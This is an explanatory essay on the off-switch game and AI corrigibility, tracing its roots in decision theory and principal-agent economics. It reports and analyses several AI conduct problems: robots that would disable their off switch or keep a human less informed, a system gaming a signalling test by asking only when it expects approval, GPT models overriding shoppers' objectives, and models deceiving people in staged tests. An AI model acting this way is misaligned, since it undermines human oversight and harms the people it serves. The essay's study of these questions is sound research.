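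The value of information still explains the robot's own choice, provided that the human's rule is fixed. She is then part of the robot's environment, like the gauge in the hotel example. The robot can work out what her answer would mean given everything it has seen, and it defers if a "yes" would indicate that acting is better and a "no" would indicate that switching off is better. Garber and colleagues prove that, as in Blackwell's theory, giving the robot more information never lowers the expected payoff with such a human.

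But giving the human more information can make the robot defer to her less often. Garber and colleagues give an example with three equally likely situations, in which the robot sees either A or B.

| | Robot sees A | Robot sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Situation 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the human ignores what she could infer from the robot's decision to ask. If she can see which situation it is, she approves only in situation 1, because the action is worth −0.5 on average in situation 2. The expected payoff is 0.33. If she can see only whether it is situation 3, she approves whenever it isn't, because the action is then worth 0.25 on average. The robot responds by asking when it sees A and switching itself off when it sees B, which raises the expected payoff to 0.5. She does better when she sees less, so a robot that wanted the best for her could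 have a reason to keep her less well informed.

The problem disappears if she understands the robot's strategy. Knowing that it asks only when it sees A, she would approve in situation 2 as well, and the sharper observation would no longer do harm. With two players, what one learns can change what the other should do, so the same fact can help or hurt depending on what each expects of the other. Good's theorem avoids this because it has one decision-maker, who uses the observation in the best way.

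People may not manage this kind of coordination. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which players who couldn't agree on a plan beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps deep about each other's thinking. Finding the best pair of rules is also computationally hard. Deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

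In the original game, Δ is both the value of the human's information and the robot's incentive to defer, so whatever raises one raises the other. When both players have private information, a new form of the theorem about payoffs still holds, but we can no longer use it to predict how often the robot will defer.

### Deference from ranked objectives

A designer can make deference independent of who knows what by rewarding it directly. Aran Nayebi does this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, using the game of Garber and colleagues with an added channel for messages from the robot. The robot has five objectives, in this order:

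1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding large or irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The first objective scores +1 if the robot waits for the human and −1 if it acts or switches itself off without asking. The robot maximises a weighted sum of all five objectives, with weights far enough apart that the lower-priority ones can't outweigh deference.

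In the file example, payoffs are never larger than 5 in either direction. Suppose the weights are 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1. Waiting gains 2 × 23 = 46 over acting on the first objective. Acting can't do better than waiting on the second, and it can gain at most 2 × 12 = 24 on truthfulness, 11 on low impact and 10 on the task, a total of 45. The robot therefore always waits, even when it has legacy code and running the code without asking would have raised the expected task payoff by 1.5.

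If the robot could send no messages, this would lower the expected payoff from 1.75 to 1. But if the message itself counts as low-impact, the robot can tell the woman which code it has, and the expected payoff is 2. Its private information affects only what it says. Giving either player more or less information can't make the robot stop waiting, so the reversals Garber and colleagues found don't occur.

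The proof doesn't use uncertainty about what the human wants. A robot that was certain the action was worth 10 to her would still wait. But in the off-switch game, a robot that is certain what the human wants has no positive reason to defer, even to a human who never errs. The value of information therefore explains one family of results about deference but not this one, which works more like a penalty for booking Alice's hotel without asking. Nor does the value of information explain the older approach of making a robot indifferent to shutdown, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues examined in 2015.

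A robot that defers regardless of information also defers when the human's answer is useless. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes an example in which acting is always worth −2, shutdown is always worth −1, and the human approves everything. The robot asks, tells the truth and carries out her decision, so she gets −2 every time. To guarantee that she doesn't lose on average, Nayebi has to add the assumptions that she stops every action she expects to be worse than shutdown and that shutdown is worth at least zero on average.

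## How much credit principal-agent economics is due

Economists could deserve credit for the off-switch result in four ways. They might have prompted the question, supplied the vocabulary for discussing it, or supplied the proof that answers it, or their theory might predict what happens in cases the original model leaves out. One field doesn't have to do all four. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of a stock option. Their question came from finance, and they solved it by turning their equation into the one physicists use for the flow of heat, though the physics of heat doesn't predict share prices.

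### Where the question came from

Hadfield-Menell told Filan in the AXRP interview that the idea for the off-switch paper "really came from two places". One was the 2015 paper on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, which he and his co-authors wanted to translate into the terms of assistance games. The other was Russell's experience of discussing the dangers of advanced AI with other researchers, who kept telling him that people could simply turn a dangerous system off. The group thought this reply left out a fairly clear point about incentives.

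Hadfield-Menell didn't mention economics as an inspiration. He was speaking roughly five years after the preprint, so his memory could have been selective, but the paper's introduction has the same starting points. It discusses Turing, Omohundro and the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues, while economics gets one paragraph near the end.

The game also needed a robot that aims at what the human wants without knowing what that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in their 2016 paper on assistance games by correcting inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers what reward they are pursuing. A robot that watched people in the morning would learn that they want coffee. If it adopted their reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. They instead gave the robot a fixed goal of maximising the human's reward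 and let it learn what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes inverse reinforcement learning as the technical starting point for his analysis.

The worry about machines with the wrong goal is also older than the economics these papers cite. The 2016 paper opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire, while the paper's earliest reference on human incentives dates from 1975.

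### Principals, agents and incentives

Economists have a much better claim to the vocabulary. In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally define the game's players as "a human or principal" and "a robot or agent". They add that misaligned goals are not unique to machines, citing Steven Kerr's article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of Kerr's examples, society hopes that university students will learn but rewards them for good grades, and some respond by cheating.

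In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues again cite Kerr, along with Robert Gibbons's survey of incentives in organisations and Jean Tirole's article on incomplete contracts. Someone reading only the reference list could easily overestimate the role of economics in the paper's origins. The list omits Good, Savage and Raiffa because the paper mentions the value-of-information theorem without citing a source.

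The borrowed words have also changed meaning. In economics, a principal usually sets an incentive, such as a sales commission, to change what an agent does. The off-switch paper calls Δ the robot's incentive to defer, but nobody sets Δ, and a farmer deciding whether to wait for a survey would have a Δ of the same form.

By 2021 the vocabulary was in the title of Hadfield-Menell's thesis, which makes three claims: that incomplete or incorrect incentives put an AI system at odds with its principals, that designers can address this by building systems that respond to uncertainty about what the principal wants, and that such problems can be modelled as cooperative assistance games. The language of principals and incentives mainly serves to explain how misalignment arises. The off-switch result comes in the next chapter, "Uncertainty".

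### Why a reward function resembles an incomplete contract

Economists also help explain why the robot is uncertain. A complete contract would specify what each party receives for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts rarely come close. Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn out to be rotten. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell mentions the pandemic lockdowns, which many contracts covered at best through a vague clause about acts of God.

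Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who compare a reward function to a contract, argue that both have gaps for similar reasons.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Designers overlook side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms is expensive | Engineering a fuller reward is expensive |
| A court couldn't verify whether some terms had been met | Nobody knows how to make a system learn some goals |
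| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward when they know more |

People also leave gaps in contracts for strategic reasons. A builder might not ask for a clause about delays, for example, because asking could reveal that delays are likely. Hadfield-Menell thinks such reasons apply less to one designer and one robot, because the robot's preferences are closer to a blank slate. He expects these reasons to matter again when a system has both a designer and a user who want different things, since each might hide information about their preferences.

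Human workers are good at filling gaps in their contracts. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. She will walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that she expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase and will ignore it.

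The incompleteness of the reward is a good explanation of why people would want an off switch, since they need a way to intervene when an unforeseen case arises. But it doesn't explain why the robot would leave the switch alone. A robot that treats an incomplete reward as complete is certain about U, so it has no positive reason to defer. A robot has such a reason only if it treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

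Hadfield-Menell and others developed a method for doing this, called inverse reward design. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach pots of gold. The robot is later sent to Hawaii, where it encounters lava. The value the reward gives lava did not affect the robot's behaviour in the place the designer had in mind, so the robot infers that the designer probably gave lava little thought, and it becomes uncertain how bad lava is. This uncertainty may not be enough to keep it away, since lava could still look acceptable on average. Hadfield-Menell made the robot averse to risk so that it would take a longer route to avoid the lava.

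The robot in this example fills a gap in its instructions by working out what the designer knew and meant. It has no interest of its own in how the gap is filled, whereas the parties to a contract usually have one. If a hurricane destroys the peas, the farmer and the buyer would each like the other to bear the loss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this "a seemingly critical difference" and describe the design of AI systems as taking place in an "ultimately cooperative" setting, which agrees with the off-switch paper's denial of any inherent misalignment. So economists can explain how Rob's instructions came to be incomplete, but all Rob and Alice have left to settle is what she wants, which is a question of fact.

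### Closer relatives of the proof

Theorem 1 is a special case of Good's theorem, so its proof uses nothing from the economics of contracts. The most closely related work in computer science is also about how a machine should help someone whose goal it doesn't know.

In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, about software that shares control with its user. His main example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to help schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then compared the expected utilities of going ahead, asking the user, and doing nothing.

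The hotel decision shows how close this is to the off-switch game. Suppose the hotel is worth 60 to Alice with probability p and −40 otherwise. She always answers correctly, but the question takes up time that is worth 5 to her. Rob's options are then worth:

Booking: 100p − 40

Doing nothing: 0

Asking: 60p − 5

Rob should do nothing if p is below about 8 per cent, book without asking if it is above 87.5 per cent, and ask if it is in between. The middle range widens as Rob loses less by asking. When Rob loses nothing by asking, Rob should ask at every probability between 0 and 1, which is Theorem 1 for a hotel with two possible values.

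Horvitz therefore had the same three options, and the same rule for choosing among them, 17 years before the off-switch preprint. But in his model the designer supplies the utility of asking as a number, whereas in the off-switch game it follows from how the human would respond. He was also trying to make software less annoying, and he didn't consider whether a program might prevent people from switching it off. The off-switch paper doesn't cite him, so the resemblance isn't evidence of influence.

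The paper does cite *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), in which Alan Fern and colleagues modelled a digital assistant that has to infer a user's hidden goal and help achieve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that they use the same type of cooperative objective. They say the main difference is that they model the human as a player in a game and vary her behaviour. Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the assistant's environment. According to the 2016 paper, making the human a player is crucial for explaining why she would teach the robot.

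Teaching plays no part in Theorem 1, however, and Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that the theorem doesn't need a second player. There he restates the off-switch game as a problem for a single decision-maker, the robot, whose environment includes a fixed rule for how the human behaves. He describes this kind of model as functionally similar to the one Fern and colleagues studied. The theorem and its proof are essentially unchanged. He no longer mentions the value of information in his section on the game, but the new mathematics fits that explanation even better than the original version did, because the human now has the same role as the gauge that replaced Alice.

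Fern and colleagues thus describe something close to the robot's general situation, and Horvitz describes something close to its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added the option of disabling an off switch and worked out when a robot would decline it. On this evidence, decision theory deserves the credit for the proof, and principal-agent economics deserves almost none.

### Cases where interests diverge

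This doesn't settle whether principal-agent economics is useful for thinking about AI. A proof's assumptions and the source of its steps show where the theorem came from, but an analogy's usefulness depends on whether it gives correct answers about new cases. Principal-agent theory could explain other AI systems well even if it explains Rob badly.

The analogy does give a wrong answer about Rob if taken too literally. In the original hotel example, Alice's veto is worth 8 even though Rob shares her interests, because he can share them without knowing what they require. The analogy might suggest that the veto is worthless, since an employer does not need to monitor the effort of an employee who fully shares the firm's interests.

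The theory is more promising when a system's reward leaves out something people care about. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem in workers with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield repeat their example of a teacher. Suppose the teacher has 10 hours a week to divide between preparing pupils for tests and teaching them to solve unfamiliar problems, and the benefit to the pupils is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each. An even split is worth 4.47, and spending all the time on tests is worth 3.16. On a fixed salary, a teacher who likes both activities equally is willing to split the time evenly. But if the school pays even a small bonus for test scores, a teacher who cares only about pay will spend all 10 hours on test preparation.

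Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward a car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for being considerate to other drivers, so designers may need to weaken the reward for speed. Hadfield-Menell goes further in his thesis, proving that if a robot keeps optimising a fixed objective that omits some of what a person values, and everything the person values depends on shared resources, the person's losses can become arbitrarily large under fairly general conditions. He compares this to an extreme version of the teacher's problem.

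One of his remedies resembles renegotiating a contract. The human checks the results at regular intervals and then either revises the objective or stops the robot. This works only if she can stop it, which he at first assumes. Later in the thesis, he uses the off-switch game to examine when a robot would let her.

Another tool is signalling. In 1973 Michael Spence showed how employers could identify able workers by offering higher pay to those with more education, provided that education is sufficiently harder for the less able. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a robot's willingness to seek human input might similarly reveal its goals, because being overruled is worse for a robot whose goals differ more from the human's. In the earlier example, where Rob earned a commission on each booking, Alice could infer from being asked that the commission was no more than 20, even if she couldn't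 see it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system could exploit a simple version of this test by asking often when it expects the human to agree and acting alone otherwise.

### Whether agency theory can predict the risks from AI

Robin Hanson, an economist, has used principal-agent theory to argue that one fear about AI is exaggerated. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a future in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, until people lose control over where society is going. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this doesn't fit what economists have found about agents.

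Hanson's argument concerns agency rents, which are the extra gains an agent can make because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. He finds it plausible that these rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI systems do twice as much for people, people might lose about twice as much through imperfect delegation, but they would still be better off. He adds that economists typically model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest rents. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom, and doubts that more capable managers would leave the child worse off.

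Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent harder to manage in these models. But the modest rents depend on other assumptions that might not hold for advanced AI. A typical model assumes that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one it chooses. A main fear about advanced AI is that it will find a harmful action nobody considered, and a model that begins with a full list of actions can't show how likely this is. Most models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract.

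Very few principal-agent models include a principal who reasons much less well than the agent, so economists haven't examined the case of the child monarch in depth. The results also depend heavily on the details of each model, so it is risky to apply them to a new kind of agent. And rents measure what the principal loses on the delegated task, not what AI systems might later do with the influence they had gained, which is a large part of Christiano's concern. Economists could model some of these cases, but the existing models are weak evidence for or against his scenario.

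Experiments can at least test whether AI systems act against the people they work for. A comment below the Overcoming Bias post describes a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson, who gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Both models sometimes overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. Phelps and Ranson argue that such conflicts are hard to train away because the company that trains a model and the many people who use it have different values.

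LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also applies the principal-agent framework to people with different interests. He treats alignment as a question of governance, including whom a system is aligned with and what is given up to align it. The off-switch game has only one human, so it can't model a disagreement about whose wishes the robot should serve.

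Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the principal-agent framework to systems in which one AI model divides a job among several others and combines their results. The supervising model can't see everything the others have read and usually doesn't see all of their reasoning. In staged tests, some models have also deceived people or other models to pursue goals of their own. The supervisor may therefore face both standard problems in economics: moral hazard, where an agent hides what it does, and adverse selection, where it hides what it is like.

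To adapt one of their examples, suppose a miner will find either $500 or $2,000 of gold, and working hard raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. The owner can't see how hard the miner works, and the miner dislikes hard work as much as losing $30. A bonus of $90 for the larger find is just enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner, and it raises the owner's expected return, before any fixed wage, from $1,000 to $1,440. The bonus works without giving the miner any new information, whereas Rob asks Alice only because he might learn something from her answer.

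Rauba and colleagues don't yet show that such incentives would work on AI models, and it is unclear what would serve as a bonus for one. But they are careful about when the framework applies. They argue that a system should be treated as a principal-agent problem if it has both unequal information and conflicting goals, and that unequal information is harmless when incentives are fully aligned and agents report truthfully. By that standard, the off-switch game isn't a principal-agent problem, because Rob and Alice have unequal information but the same goal.
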